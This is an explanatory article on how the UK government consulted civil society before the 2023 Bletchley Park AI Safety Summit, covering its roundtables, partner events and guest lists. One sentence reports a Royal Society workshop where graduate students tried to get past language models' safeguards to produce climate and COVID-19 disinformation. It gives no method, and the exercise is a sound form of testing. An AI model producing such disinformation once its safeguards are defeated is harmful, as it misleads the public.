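# Civil society and government AI safety policy: roundtables and the question of whose views count

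## What counts as civil society, and how can a government consult it on AI safety?

Civil society consists of organised groups outside government and business, such as charities, trade unions, rights groups, campaigns and many think tanks. Governments consult these groups on artificial intelligence (AI) policy, as they do in other fields, and usually decide which groups to ask, when and on which questions. In AI policy, those decisions are disputed. Companies build the most advanced systems and know most about them, while most of the people they affect never meet the officials who write the rules. Civil society groups claim to speak for some of those people, and they disagree with governments, companies and one another about which harms deserve attention first.

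Much of the dispute goes back to the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the meeting as the first of its kind. The countries present agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the opportunities and risks of AI. Because the government limited the summit to around 100 participants, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran events and online question sessions beforehand for people not attending.

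### Where civil society begins and ends

Official definitions of civil society vary, even within one government. The UK government's *Civil Society Covenant* (2025), which sets out how the state and voluntary organisations should treat each other, covers charities, trade unions, faith groups, informal local associations, co-operatives, social enterprises, philanthropists and investors with a social purpose. Its summary adds "purpose-driven businesses". Neither list includes universities. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government's introduction to the Bletchley meeting, named academics and civil society representatives as separate kinds of participant, but the government's published attendee list put both under one heading.

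Universities could count as civil society because academics work outside both government and industry and often criticise both. But a professor who attends because she knows how to test a language model does not represent tenants, patients or warehouse workers, and companies may fund her laboratory. National academies such as the Royal Society and the British Academy are also hard to classify, because they are self-governing bodies of elected scholars but receive public money. The UK government chose them as partners for two of its four official pre-Summit events. The other two partners were techUK, a trade association for technology companies, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

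Some non-profit organisations have companies among their members or funders. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019) reported that the Partnership on AI's members then included Amazon and the Chinese technology company Baidu, as well as the free-expression group Article 19, a research institute at the Australian National University, United Nations agencies and the BBC. The same report noted that member corporations fund the World Economic Forum, which had begun to design AI governance frameworks with governments and companies. An official who invites either body may therefore not hear a view independent of business.

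Most definitions of civil society include philanthropic funders. The Covenant names them, and the head of the Association of Charitable Foundations belongs to the advisory group behind it. A foundation can pay for research that no company or ministry would support. But it usually answers to its trustees and has no members who could vote them out, so several of its grantees at one roundtable may offer less varied views than their separate names suggest.

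These distinctions affect what a government can claim about its consultation. If universities, academies and company-backed institutes all count, officials can report strong civil society attendance at a meeting with no union or disability charity present. *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (Fung, 2006) proposes tests that reveal more than a headcount: whether participants represent the relevant population, whether the organisers have left out important interests, whether participants have the information and competence to judge well, and whether they are accountable to people who do not take part. A small research institute may do well on competence and poorly on accountability, while a large union may do the reverse.

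### Frontier AI and AI safety

In 2023, the UK government defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. The definition sets no threshold of computing power or test performance, so the systems it covers change as companies release better ones.

The government acknowledged that the term AI safety "does not currently have a universally agreed definition". It proposed to treat AI safety as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, including deliberate and accidental harms, physical, psychological and economic harms, and harms at any scale from one person to the whole world. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *The increasing impact of AI* quotes a narrower definition from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown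 University, which describes AI safety as a branch of machine learning research that looks for the causes of unintended behaviour in AI systems and develops tools to make them reliable. Under the government's definition, the people to consult could include almost anyone an AI system might harm, rather than mostly engineers.

The summit's agenda was much narrower than the government's definition of AI safety. It concentrated on misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. The government said that it did not mean to minimise misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, but it thought existing international bodies and domestic policy were better places to address them. It did welcome discussion of AI's wider effects at events before the summit, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement*. A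 charity that works on biased hiring software therefore counted as an expert on AI safety under the government's definition but had little to contribute to the summit's planned agenda.

The same tension arose over the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023 to study advanced AI. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave its mission as minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. His department also said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", according to The Independent's *Experts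 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle said the work itself would not change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, objected that the narrower remit risked leaving a range of harms unaddressed, and that it was unclear who else in government would deal with them. By June 2026 the AI Security Institute had become part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the UK government.

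### Six forms of consultation

Fung sorts forms of participation by who takes part, how they communicate and reach decisions, and how much authority their conclusions carry. A group deciding whether to accept a government's invitation also has reason to ask what material it will see, how early officials will hear its views, and what they will owe it afterwards.

In an open written consultation, a department publishes a proposal with questions, and anyone may answer before the deadline. Participants select themselves, and Fung observes that open processes tend to attract people who are wealthier, better educated or more strongly opinionated than the general public. Under the Cabinet Office's *Consultation Principles 2018*, UK departments should consult while a policy is at a formative stage and should not ask about anything on which they already hold a final view. They should then publish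 an explanation of how the responses informed the policy within 12 weeks, or say why they cannot. The principles also recognise that charities may need longer to reply than businesses. The principles have no legal force, and monitoring is limited. When asked in Parliament how many consultations had received a response within 12 weeks, the minister Lord Young of Cookham replied that the government did not hold the information centrally in the form requested (Parallel Parliament, *Public Consultation*, 2019).

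Firmer rules apply where an authority has a legal duty to consult, under statute or common law. In *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014) the UK Supreme Court affirmed four requirements. The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for an intelligent response, allow adequate time, and conscientiously take the results into account. Haringey, a London council, had asked residents how to share out a cut in council tax relief. It did not mention that it could raise the tax, reduce services or draw on its reserves instead, and only about 20 of 1,287 responses mentioned other ways of covering the shortfall. The court held the consultation unlawful but did not make the council repeat it. The response figures show how strongly wording shapes the answers. If a government asks how to manage frontier risks, few replies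 will argue that it has chosen the wrong risks. An invited discussion about an AI summit will often fall outside any duty to consult, in which case the four requirements are good practice that participants cannot enforce.

A private roundtable is quicker and more selective. Ministers or officials invite perhaps a dozen organisations, circulate an agenda and sometimes a short paper, and listen for an hour or two. They can hold one at any stage, including after they have settled the main decisions. Afterwards they have to give participants only what they promised, which may be a brief published note or no record at all. In private, a charity can criticise a minister more frankly and an official can ask naive questions, but outsiders cannot check who raised what or whether anyone answered.

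Ministers appoint the members of a standing advisory body for a term and consult them repeatedly. Members may see unpublished drafts in confidence, and can raise a subject before officials have decided what to ask. The group behind the Civil Society Covenant has 15 members, most of them leaders of umbrella organisations such as the Trades Union Congress and the National Council for Voluntary Organisations. A standing body's terms of reference may require the government to publish a reply to its advice, or may be weak enough to let ministers stop calling meetings.

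In expert review, organisers or authors choose people for their knowledge to comment on a draft before publication. Reviewers have a specific text to correct and can challenge a claim or point out a missing study, but someone else has already set the scope. Good practice is to answer each comment in writing, as the UN's climate science panel does. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) announced that the countries at Bletchley had agreed to support an "independent and inclusive" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, which gave AI policy a setting for this kind of review.

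A seat at a negotiation gives a group the most direct access to the wording of a rule. The convening government or institution decides whom to admit, and usually admits what Fung calls professional stakeholders, the paid representatives of organised interests. They see working drafts and can speak before the wording is settled. Their power depends on their status, since a full party can withhold agreement but an observer can only comment. Taking part is expensive for small organisations, because negotiations run for months and favour groups that can send the same lawyer to every session.

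A citizens' panel consults individuals instead of organisations. The organisers draw members of the public by lot, brief them, let them question experts and give them time to deliberate before making recommendations. Fung calls random selection "the best guarantee of descriptive representativeness". The panel's influence depends on when the government commissions it and whether the government commits in advance to reply publicly. Civil society groups may give evidence or help design the briefing, but a panel chosen by lot lacks a union's or rights group's long experience of a problem and ability to keep pressing after the meeting ends.

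Governments often combine these forms. Fung points out that in administrative rulemaking, members of the public comment at hearings and regulators then decide on their own.

### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known scale for judging such arrangements comes from Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. Sherry Arnstein had advised the US Department of Housing and Urban Development on Model Cities, a federal programme to renew poor urban neighbourhoods, and she had seen many cities claim resident participation that changed nothing. She defined citizen participation as citizen power, meaning a redistribution of power that brings excluded people into decisions on goals, money and programmes. Her ladder has eight rungs:

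| Rung | Arnstein's grouping |
|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation |

Informing is a one-way flow of information from officials to citizens. Consultation invites opinions with no assurance that anyone will act on them. Arnstein's example is a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, where officials asked a hostile crowd of residents to vote by show of hands on whether they favoured a health clinic, and presented this as participation in planning. Placation lets citizens advise, often through a committee, while officials keep the right to judge the advice. In a partnership, officials and citizens negotiate and share decisions under rules that neither can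 change alone. Residents of one Philadelphia neighbourhood won five of eleven seats on the programme's policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their own organisation and staff, and the right to review every plan before it went to the city council.

By this measure, most consultation on AI policy ranks low. Written consultations and roundtables belong on the fourth rung and advisory bodies on the fifth. A citizens' panel ranks no higher unless the government commits to following its result, and only a negotiating seat with real bargaining power reaches the sixth. Arnstein also doubted that officials would share power voluntarily. About 15 of the first 75 Model Cities had achieved significant power-sharing, and in all but one of them this happened because citizens angrily demanded it.

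She acknowledged that the ladder was a simplification, since neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc and real programmes might need 150 rungs. She also listed arguments against full community control, including that it costs more, fragments public services and lets opportunists claim to speak for the poor.

The main criticism of the ladder is that it assumes higher rungs are better. Fung accepts it as a corrective to naive enthusiasm for participation but calls it defective as an analytic tool, because it both describes how much influence people have and implies that they should have more. He argues that in some settings a consultative role suits the public better than control. *The snakes and ladders of user involvement* (Tritter and McCallum, 2006) draws on health services research to argue that focusing only on power neglects the different kinds of knowledge that patients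 and professionals hold. It adds that for some people taking part is a goal in itself.

The criticism applies especially to civil society and AI. Arnstein wrote about residents and the streets they lived in, whereas a charity or think tank is an intermediary whose claim to represent anyone is open to question. If a campaign group held a veto over a safety rule, voters could not remove it as they can a minister. Some evidence on weapons-related capabilities is also too dangerous to share widely. These points don't excuse consulting people after the decision has been made, and Arnstein's complaint about empty ritual still stands. Her article also describes a consultation that worked without any transfer of power. Planners in Denver had assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit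 and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to create credit institutions in the neighbourhood instead.

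## What did the UK's roundtables before the 2023 AI Safety Summit involve?

Before the AI Safety Summit, the UK government consulted outside groups mainly through private roundtables. The programme ran from late August to the end of October 2023. It began with one meeting of eight organisations, and DSIT announced four events with partner bodies in September. On the eve of the summit the government reported a total of 24. Members of the public could take part in two question sessions on social media.

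### The first roundtable and the September objectives

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023. Five days later, a member of the House of Lords asked how the government would include civil society, academics and "those who have experienced algorithmic harm". Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, described the summit in his reply as a meeting of key countries, leading technology companies and researchers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). In July, the Labour MP Darren Jones asked what consultation the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had held with civil society on the summit. Paul Scully, another DSIT minister, named none in his answer. He pointed to the consultation on the AI Regulation White Paper, the government's proposals for domestic rules, and said DSIT would approach the summit in the "same spirit" (StreetGuide,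 *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

Officials were already consulting specialists separately. Between April and September, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) drew on more than 50 experts for its paper on the risks of frontier AI, and acknowledged that their deadlines were often "unreasonable". Unlike most of the later roundtable guests, these experts could contribute to a specific document.

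The first meeting with civil society came at the end of August. On 4 September the UK government said that Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had hosted a roundtable the week before with "a cross-section of civil society groups", which it did not name. One entry in the ministerial meetings that DSIT later published fits the description, a "Roundtable on AI" on 29 August. The guests came from:

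- the British Computing Society, a professional body
- the Yale Digital Ethics Centre
- the Centre for the Governance of AI
- Demos, a think tank
- the Alan Turing Institute
- the Trades Union Congress (TUC)
- the Ada Lovelace Institute
- the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank on extreme risks

The list includes groups from both sides of the argument over which AI harms matter most. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience study severe risks from advanced systems, while the TUC and the Ada Lovelace Institute have concentrated on AI already in use. But most of the guests were researchers, and only the TUC represented workers. No group on the list was made up of people harmed by algorithms, although the Lords question had mentioned them. Neither DSIT nor the guests appear to have published an account of the discussion. Donelan met the AI company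 Anthropic separately that day and had met Google's DeepMind five days earlier.

Six days after the roundtable, the government published five objectives for the summit: a shared understanding of frontier AI's risks, a process for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, joint research on safety, and a demonstration of how safe AI could do good. It said that the objectives built on "initial stakeholder consultation and evidence-gathering" and belonged to an "iterative and consultative process". The eight organisations may have influenced the objectives, but the government did not say which comments it had used. According to a written statement to the UK Parliament, formal engagement with countries and frontier AI organisations began on 4 September, so the civil society roundtable came before the formal process.

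### The partner events and the public question sessions

On 25 September the government announced four official pre-Summit events. Tech Monitor presented them as a response to concern that large technology companies would shape the agenda. UKTN's *UK unveils AI events ahead of safety summit* (2023) quoted Donelan as "determined to keep the public informed and invested in shaping the direction we take".

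| Date in October | Host | Announced subject | Known participants | Published account of the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Alan Turing Institute | UK strengths in AI safety; international collaboration | Donelan; no other names | None known |
| 12 | British Academy | AI for the public good | Camrose; 29 organisations | Summary note by the Academy |
| 17 | techUK | Opportunities, risks and the technology sector's solutions | Donelan and Camrose; more than 130 entries, mostly companies | None known |
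| 25 | Royal Society | AI safety risks across scientific disciplines | Donelan and Camrose; a few named scientists and officials | One participant's diary |

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* promised everyone else a chance to ask questions and share views "directly with government". Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, was to take questions on X on 2 October, and Donelan was to do the same on LinkedIn. Tech Monitor had reported that her session would be on 18 October, but the government moved it to 16 October. The third item listed as public engagement was a livestream of the summit's keynote speeches, which ranks no higher than "informing" on Arnstein's ladder.

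In a written answer on 26 October, published by Parallel Parliament, Camrose defended the government's wider record in response to a peer's question about public participation and citizens' assemblies. In City A.M.'s *Why the next part of the Government's AI safety plan should be citizen engagement*, the peer noted that Camrose had cited the pre-Summit engagement and more than 400 responses to each of two earlier consultations, on the national AI strategy and the White Paper. The peer objected that the only open parts of the pre-Summit engagement were the sessions on X and LinkedIn, and asked for citizens' assemblies or online tools such as Polis, which Taiwan had used to gather public views on regulating Uber. The criticism accurately describes what the government itself ran, but some of its partners held open events, including a free evening panel at the Royal Society.

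### The British Academy roundtable

The best-documented event is "Possibilities of AI for the public good: the summit and beyond", held on 12 October at the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences. Its subject was broader than the summit's. In its summary note, the British Academy (2023) explained that the summit would focus on the safety risks of frontier AI, so the government was engaging more widely "to ensure that other important issues are also discussed".

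The Academy described the meeting as a private one between DSIT officials and experts from the social sciences, humanities and arts. DSIT's list of ministers' meetings (DSIT, 2024) shows that Camrose took part and names 29 organisations. Thirteen were universities or academic institutes, including Oxford, Leeds, Gothenburg and Harvard, and two were national academies, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. The rest included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Institute for the Future of Work, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Publishers Association and several small firms. Also on the list were Citizens Advice and the Good Things Foundation, a charity that helps people get online, which both deal directly with people who have trouble with services or technology. DSIT listed no trade union and no developer of frontier models. Because it did not name the organisations'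 representatives, outsiders cannot tell how many attended from each or who spoke.

The Academy's note covers the conversation under five headings: the balance between near-term and long-term risks, the UK's place in the world, regulation, public engagement, and the effects of AI on industries and work. The Academy did not publish the questions officials asked the group.

Under the first heading, participants challenged the summit's priorities. They wanted policymakers to address near-term and medium-term risks as well as distant ones. They warned that highlighting "speculative, long-term risks" could make the public less confident that anyone was dealing with present ones, and so more pessimistic and fearful about AI. They also pointed out that researchers had worked on AI safety and responsibility for years before the summit. They suggested comparing AI with the car, whose adoption required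 new roads and rules as well as new engineering.

According to the Academy's account of the discussion, the UK was unlikely to be "the very top global leader in AI innovation" and could not control how other countries used AI, but it could lead on responsibility and safety and use its international position to influence others.

The participants based their arguments about regulation on problems regulators already faced. They said large language models could worsen disinformation during elections and wars, online abuse, financial crime and cybercrime, and that biased models had already reinforced inequality. The UK had taken several years to develop its online safety legislation, and AI would change faster than that, so regulators needed expert staff and powers to step in quickly. No single set of rules would suit every sector. The participants also raised market power, because training a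 large model takes so much computing power that perhaps only a few companies can do it, most of them outside the UK. Regulators therefore had to consider monopoly. Public bodies might be unable to build their own models, so they needed enough expertise to buy AI systems well.

In the section on the public, participants recalled the backlash against genetically modified organisms, which they blamed on ineffective public engagement, and feared that the government might repeat the mistake with AI. They advised it to ask people repeatedly which benefits they wanted, such as better social housing, improved food systems or fair responses to climate change. On work and the economy, they concentrated on the creative industries, where AI raised unresolved questions of copyright and licensing. They also asked for funding and time for social scientists to study AI's effects as they emerged.

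These points were specific enough for an official to act on, but the note is an incomplete record of the meeting. The Academy attributed no view to any person or organisation and gave no sign of disagreement, although a meeting that included both the Publishers Association and AI firms could easily have produced some. It also left out anything Camrose or the officials said in reply, so readers cannot tell whether the government accepted, rejected or even discussed any of the group's points.

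### Records of the other partner events

Much less is public about the Alan Turing Institute's event the day before. DSIT recorded Donelan's attendance as a visit and roundtable discussion "to discuss AI" and named no participant except the institute. Neither DSIT nor the institute appears to have published a note of the discussion. The announced subject was existing UK strengths and opportunities for international collaboration, which was closer to the summit's agenda than the subject of the British Academy's event.

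The techUK event on 17 October was by far the largest of the four. techUK told members that the meeting would last two hours, in person and online, and that they could show their work and tell the government what a good summit outcome would look like. Demand was so high that techUK stopped taking expressions of interest. DSIT's entry for Donelan lists more than 130 names, so an equal share of the speaking time would have been less than a minute each. The list includes Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, several banks and law firms, and the defence companies BAE Systems and Anduril. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and the coding charity School of Code were among the few that were neither companies nor business bodies. DSIT's entry for Camrose at the same event names only 16 organisations, so the official attendance records are inconsistent.

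No account of that discussion seems to exist either. Three weeks after the summit, Katherine Holden of techUK wrote a list of priorities for the government (Holden, 2023). *Beyond the AI Safety Summit* asked ministers to consider the pre-summit discussions when setting a clear approach to AI governance. It gives techUK's position after the summit and is not a record of the October meeting.

The Royal Society's workshop on 25 October is better documented because one participant wrote about it. The Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, invited senior scientists from universities and industry to scan their fields for risks from AI. It said in the event notice, *Science x AI Safety* (2023), that the information would "shape discussions held at the Summit" and inform its own forthcoming report. Gina Neff, who led a Cambridge research centre on technology and democracy, wrote the next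 day in *AI Safety Summit Diary* (2023) that she sat with Camrose, the mathematician Frank Kelly, Areeq Chowdhury of the Royal Society and Ottoline Leyser, head of the UK's main research funding agency. Their task was "to imagine the risks AI could pose to science", but Neff did not list the risks they came up with.

In the afternoon, the Society ran a second workshop, where graduate students tried to get past language models' safeguards and produce disinformation about climate change and COVID-19. In the evening, Neff and other Royal Society speakers discussed short-, medium- and long-term risks at the free public panel. Computer Weekly reported that they also discussed the recent emphasis on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Neff said that AI safety "isn't just a challenge for the future" and already affected employers and workers.

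The workshop's material was used in a report by the Royal Society, not the government. Chowdhury (2024), in *Science in the age of AI*, listed both October workshops among the sources for the report of the same name, alongside more than 30 interviews and several roundtables. The Royal Society says more than 100 researchers contributed to the report, so readers cannot tell which material came from the pre-Summit workshop.

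### From four events to 24

On 31 October the UK government published its summary of the engagement, counting six partners and 24 events "that will have been held". The two new partners were the Founders Forum, a network of technology entrepreneurs, and the British Standards Institution (BSI), the national standards body. The other four were two academies, a research institute and a trade association. None of the six was a trade union, a rights group or a charity that gives help or advice to the public.

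The government described some of the other events but did not list all 24. It mentioned a roundtable for senior business leaders, one for venture capital firms and one for think tanks. DSIT's records of ministers' meetings make it possible to identify several of them:

- On 18 October Scully met about two dozen start-ups and investors together with the Founders Forum, including Stability AI and Synthesia.
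- On 25 October Donelan met ten think tanks, including the Tony Blair Institute, Chatham House, the Adam Smith Institute and the Taxpayers' Alliance. Demos had also attended in August, but the Ada Lovelace Institute and the two organisations that specialise in severe AI risks were not on this list.
- On the same day she met eight venture capital investors with Clifford.
- On 26 October Scully discussed AI policy with 28 organisations, including Mastercard, Morrisons, Santander and the Open University. This may have been the roundtable for business leaders.

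The government said that ministers attended most of the 24 events, which means at least 13. About ten entries in DSIT's records could be among these, if the count includes the August roundtable and Donelan's visit on 30 October to the AI Fringe, a series of talks and debates around the summit. The British Academy's *Joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* described the Fringe as separate from the summit. Ministers in other departments may have attended the rest. BSI sent someone to the techUK meeting, but DSIT's records do not name a separate BSI event. They would not include an event that officials attended without a minister.

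British diplomats also held discussions abroad. The embassy in the Philippines brought together people from business, universities and government on 17 October, according to the UK government's *PH AI Leaders engage in roundtable with UK Ambassador*. Neff attended a gathering at the British ambassador's residence in Dublin. The government did not say whether either event was among its 24.

Camrose also held one-to-one meetings, mostly with companies. Between 20 and 30 October he met 20 companies to discuss the summit, including xAI, Mistral and Palantir. In the same period he had four meetings with people outside industry: UKBlackTech, a network for Black people in technology; the consumer group Which?; Natalie Byrom, a legal researcher; and Connected by Data, which had helped to coordinate an open letter asking for communities, workers and civil society to be heard. The last three took place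 on 30 October, two days before the summit opened. Officials need technical information from companies that build or sell AI systems, and some of it may be commercially confidential. But a group with its own meeting can also spend all of it pressing one point, which a guest at a table of 29 cannot do.

### The government's published summary

The government grouped the views under four headings: AI's opportunities, its risks to society, international leadership and regulation. Some participants suggested training language models on government data, but noted the risks of giving access to it. Participants also discussed deepfakes, bias, job losses, autonomous weapons and phishing scams written with AI. Businesses thought the UK already led in developing safe ways to deploy AI. Some participants favoured open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, and others asked for a wider range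 of organisations to help write technical standards. Some supported regulating the results of AI use rather than particular technologies. Participants also warned that complicated rules could favour large foreign companies over small British ones, and called this a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry turns the rules to its own advantage.

The government attached unusually strong caveats to its summary of these views. It said they did not represent government policy and should not be taken as "a majority or consensus view". Each came from either "a plurality of participants" or "at least one participant", and nobody had to support a claim with evidence. This was honest, since the organisers had not sought agreement and a false consensus would have misled readers more, but it makes the summary hard to use. One guest's remark and a complaint raised at every event could be attributed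 in the same way, usually to "some participants" or "event attendees". The techUK list was more than four times as long as the British Academy's, so readers also need to know which groups held a view to judge how widely it was shared.

The government's summary can be partly checked against the Academy's note. Several of the note's points appear in the summary, including concerns about disinformation, bias, online harms, financial crime and monopoly power, and the case for involving social scientists and the public. The summary omits the note's main criticism, a warning from the Academy's participants that a focus on speculative risks could damage public confidence. The government wrote that people at the sessions "broadly agreed" with the frontier risks on the summit's agenda and had raised additional ones. Both statements could be true of 24 events taken together, but a reader of the official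 summary would not learn that anyone had questioned the summit's emphasis.

The two documents also explain public unease differently. The Academy's group attributed it partly to the prominence of distant risks and to the danger of poor public engagement. According to the government's document, more communication about AI's benefits would help overcome "public scepticism and fears, which are hindering its adoption".

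In its summary, the government took the wide range of views as a sign that people lacked a shared understanding of the risks. It saw "significant benefit" in a synthesis of the evidence from around the world and said the UK was well placed to lead one. Sunak had already proposed an international expert panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate science panel, in a speech on 26 October, five days before the summary came out. It is therefore unclear from the summary whether the roundtables led to the idea or ministers found support in them for a plan they already had.

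Under "next steps", the government said it had already begun to address some of the issues. It gave the example of the AI Safety Institute, which it said would study social harms such as bias as well as cyber and biological risks. Ministers narrowed that remit in 2025. The government did not say in the summary which suggestions it accepted. Officials published the summary six days after the last of the four original partner events and only a day before the summit, so participants had almost no time to correct it and delegates had little time to read it.

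### What could the outcomes still change?

On 25 September, the government promised that the outcomes of the four partner events would "feed directly into the Summit planning", but it had already settled much of the plan. It had set the summit's five objectives three weeks earlier. The document that announced the events also set a narrow agenda for the summit, which left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other forums. An expert who wanted the summit to give those subjects equal weight was therefore asking the government to reverse a published decision.

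The UK government published its *AI Safety Summit programme* (2023) on Monday 16 October. The British Academy roundtable had taken place the previous Thursday, leaving only one full working day in between. The first two events could have led to late changes in the programme, though there was little time to make them. The techUK roundtable on 17 October and the Royal Society workshop on 25 October came too late to affect the published version. Donelan's LinkedIn session took place on the day the programme was published.

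A more generous reading of the promise is that planning a summit also includes preparing speeches, briefing session chairs and choosing questions for them to ask, all of which officials can do after publishing a timetable. One session on the first day concerned the risks of frontier AI to society, so officials could have used points from the British Academy there. Donelan met the chairs of the summit's roundtables on 30 October, after all four partner events. In the chair's statement at the end of the summit, the UK government credited the earlier conversations, including those hosted by the four partners, with helping to make "substantive, practical discussion" possible, but it did not name a question, session or commitment that had come from any of them.

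The Royal Society said beforehand that its workshop would shape the summit's discussions. The British Academy was more cautious, writing after its event that the outcomes had "aimed to feed directly into the Summit planning". The four legal requirements for a compulsory consultation did not apply to these events. If they had, the events would probably have come too late to count as consultation while the summit's scope was still being formed, but they could still have been early enough to influence what people said in its sessions.

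## Who was invited to Bletchley Park, and why did other groups object?

The pre-Summit events could affect the summit's discussions only through its attendees, and for most of October 2023 outsiders did not know who they would be. On 23 October Byline Times (2023) complained that the guest list was unclear, with "seemingly no way to find out". Officials added the list to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023) on 31 October, the day before the summit opened, according to the page's update log. By then more than 100 organisations and individuals had signed an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity.

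### The published guest list

The UK government listed 120 countries and organisations. It put 46 under academia and civil society, 40 under industry, 27 under governments and seven under multilateral organisations, such as the United Nations and the OECD. The 27 governments do not include the UK, which was the host. Academia and civil society had the most entries, but the heading covered very different kinds of organisation.

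The table below places each of the 46 entries in one group. Universities, their departments, national academies and academic research institutes form one group, whatever they study. State bodies and grant-makers form another. The remaining organisations are grouped by whether they work mainly on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, on the rights of people affected by AI and the accountability of those who build and use it, or on broader research.

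| Group | Entries | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Universities, academies and academic institutes | 24 | Alan Turing Institute; Berkman Center (Harvard); Blavatnik School of Government; British Academy; Chinese Academy of Sciences; Columbia; ETH AI Center; Institute for Advanced Study; Liverpool John Moores; Mila; National University of Cordoba; National University of Singapore; Oxford Internet Institute; Responsible AI UK; Royal Society; Stanford Cyber Policy Institute; Stanford; Montréal; University College Cork; Birmingham; Berkeley; Oxford; Southern California; Virginia |
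| Think tanks and other research groups | 7 | Brookings Institution; Carnegie Endowment; Cohere for AI; Collective Intelligence Project; Partnership on AI; RAND Corporation; Real ML |
| Groups focused on catastrophic risk | 6 | Alignment Research Center; Centre for AI Safety; Centre for Long-Term Resilience; Centre for the Governance of AI; Concordia AI; Future of Life Institute |
| Rights and accountability groups | 5 | Ada Lovelace Institute; AI Now Institute; Algorithmic Justice League; Centre for Democracy and Technology; Mozilla Foundation |
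| Funders and public bodies | 4 | Advanced Research and Invention Agency; African Commission on Human and People's Rights; Open Philanthropy; Technology Innovation Institute |

The Ada Lovelace Institute could instead count as a think tank, and Real ML might belong with the accountability groups, but more than half the entries would still be academic. Some of these share an institution, with three from Oxford and two from Stanford.

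Because the entries are organisations, they also reveal little about the attendees' views. Berkeley, for example, employs both Stuart Russell, who argued before the summit that advanced AI could threaten human survival, and Deborah Raji, who signed a statement at the summit calling for action on harms already occurring. The UK government did not say whom each organisation sent, or how many people. In the chair's statement, it counted about 150 representatives over the two days, which suggests that most organisations sent only one.

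A few entries don't fit the official headings well. Academia and civil society included the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a UK public body that funds research, and the African Commission on Human and People's Rights, which belongs to the African Union. The agency's chair, Matt Clifford, was helping to organise the summit. Under industry, the government listed Apollo Research, the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the Omidyar Group, which is best known for philanthropy. Moving those three to academia and civil society would raise that group to 49 entries and reduce industry to 37.

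The list includes no trade unions, consumer groups or disability charities. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, probably comes closest to representing people harmed by algorithms. Only six of the 46 organisations listed are based outside Europe and North America.

The government had met some of the missing groups while preparing for the summit. Four of the eight organisations at Donelan's roundtable in August received places: the Alan Turing Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The other four, the TUC, Demos, the British Computing Society and the Yale Digital Ethics Centre, did not. All four original partners for the pre-Summit events were on the list, where techUK was classed as industry.

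### Open roundtables on the first day

Only invited guests could attend the sessions of 1 November, which the UK government described as an "open, interdisciplinary conversation". The organisers kept journalists out of the roundtables, and UKTN reported that the press had to stay in a media centre in a separate building. The chairs summed up their sessions in a livestream at the end of the day, and the government published short written summaries.

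The summit held eight roundtables. Four dealt with risks from frontier AI: misuse, unpredictable advances, loss of control, and the effects of its wide use in society. The other four asked what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. People from the academia and civil society list chaired four of the eight: Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences) on unpredictable advances, Marietje Schaake (Stanford) on society, Rebecca Finlay (Partnership on AI) on national policy, and Tino Cuéllar (Carnegie Endowment) on international action. Ministers or officials from Canada, Singapore and the UK chaired the rest.

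According to the UK government's published summaries, the discussions covered more than what the technology might do in future. Schaake's group described the risks of known frontier systems as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". It wanted governments to apply existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property, and to include a wide range of citizens, including young people, in bodies such as advisory boards. Finlay's group thought existing harms needed attention alongside emerging ones. Participants in the scientists' session, chaired by the UK's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, thought AI companies should have to prove their products safe. They also warned about concentrated power and asked for more voices from the public.

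McLean put this more strongly in the livestream, where she said decision-makers had to find ways to "not just consult with the public, but actually hear what they have to say", Computer Weekly reported. So two of the eight groups said that people outside the room should have more influence. But the chairs did not attribute points to participants, so it is impossible to tell whether civil society guests raised this or whether ministers and companies agreed.

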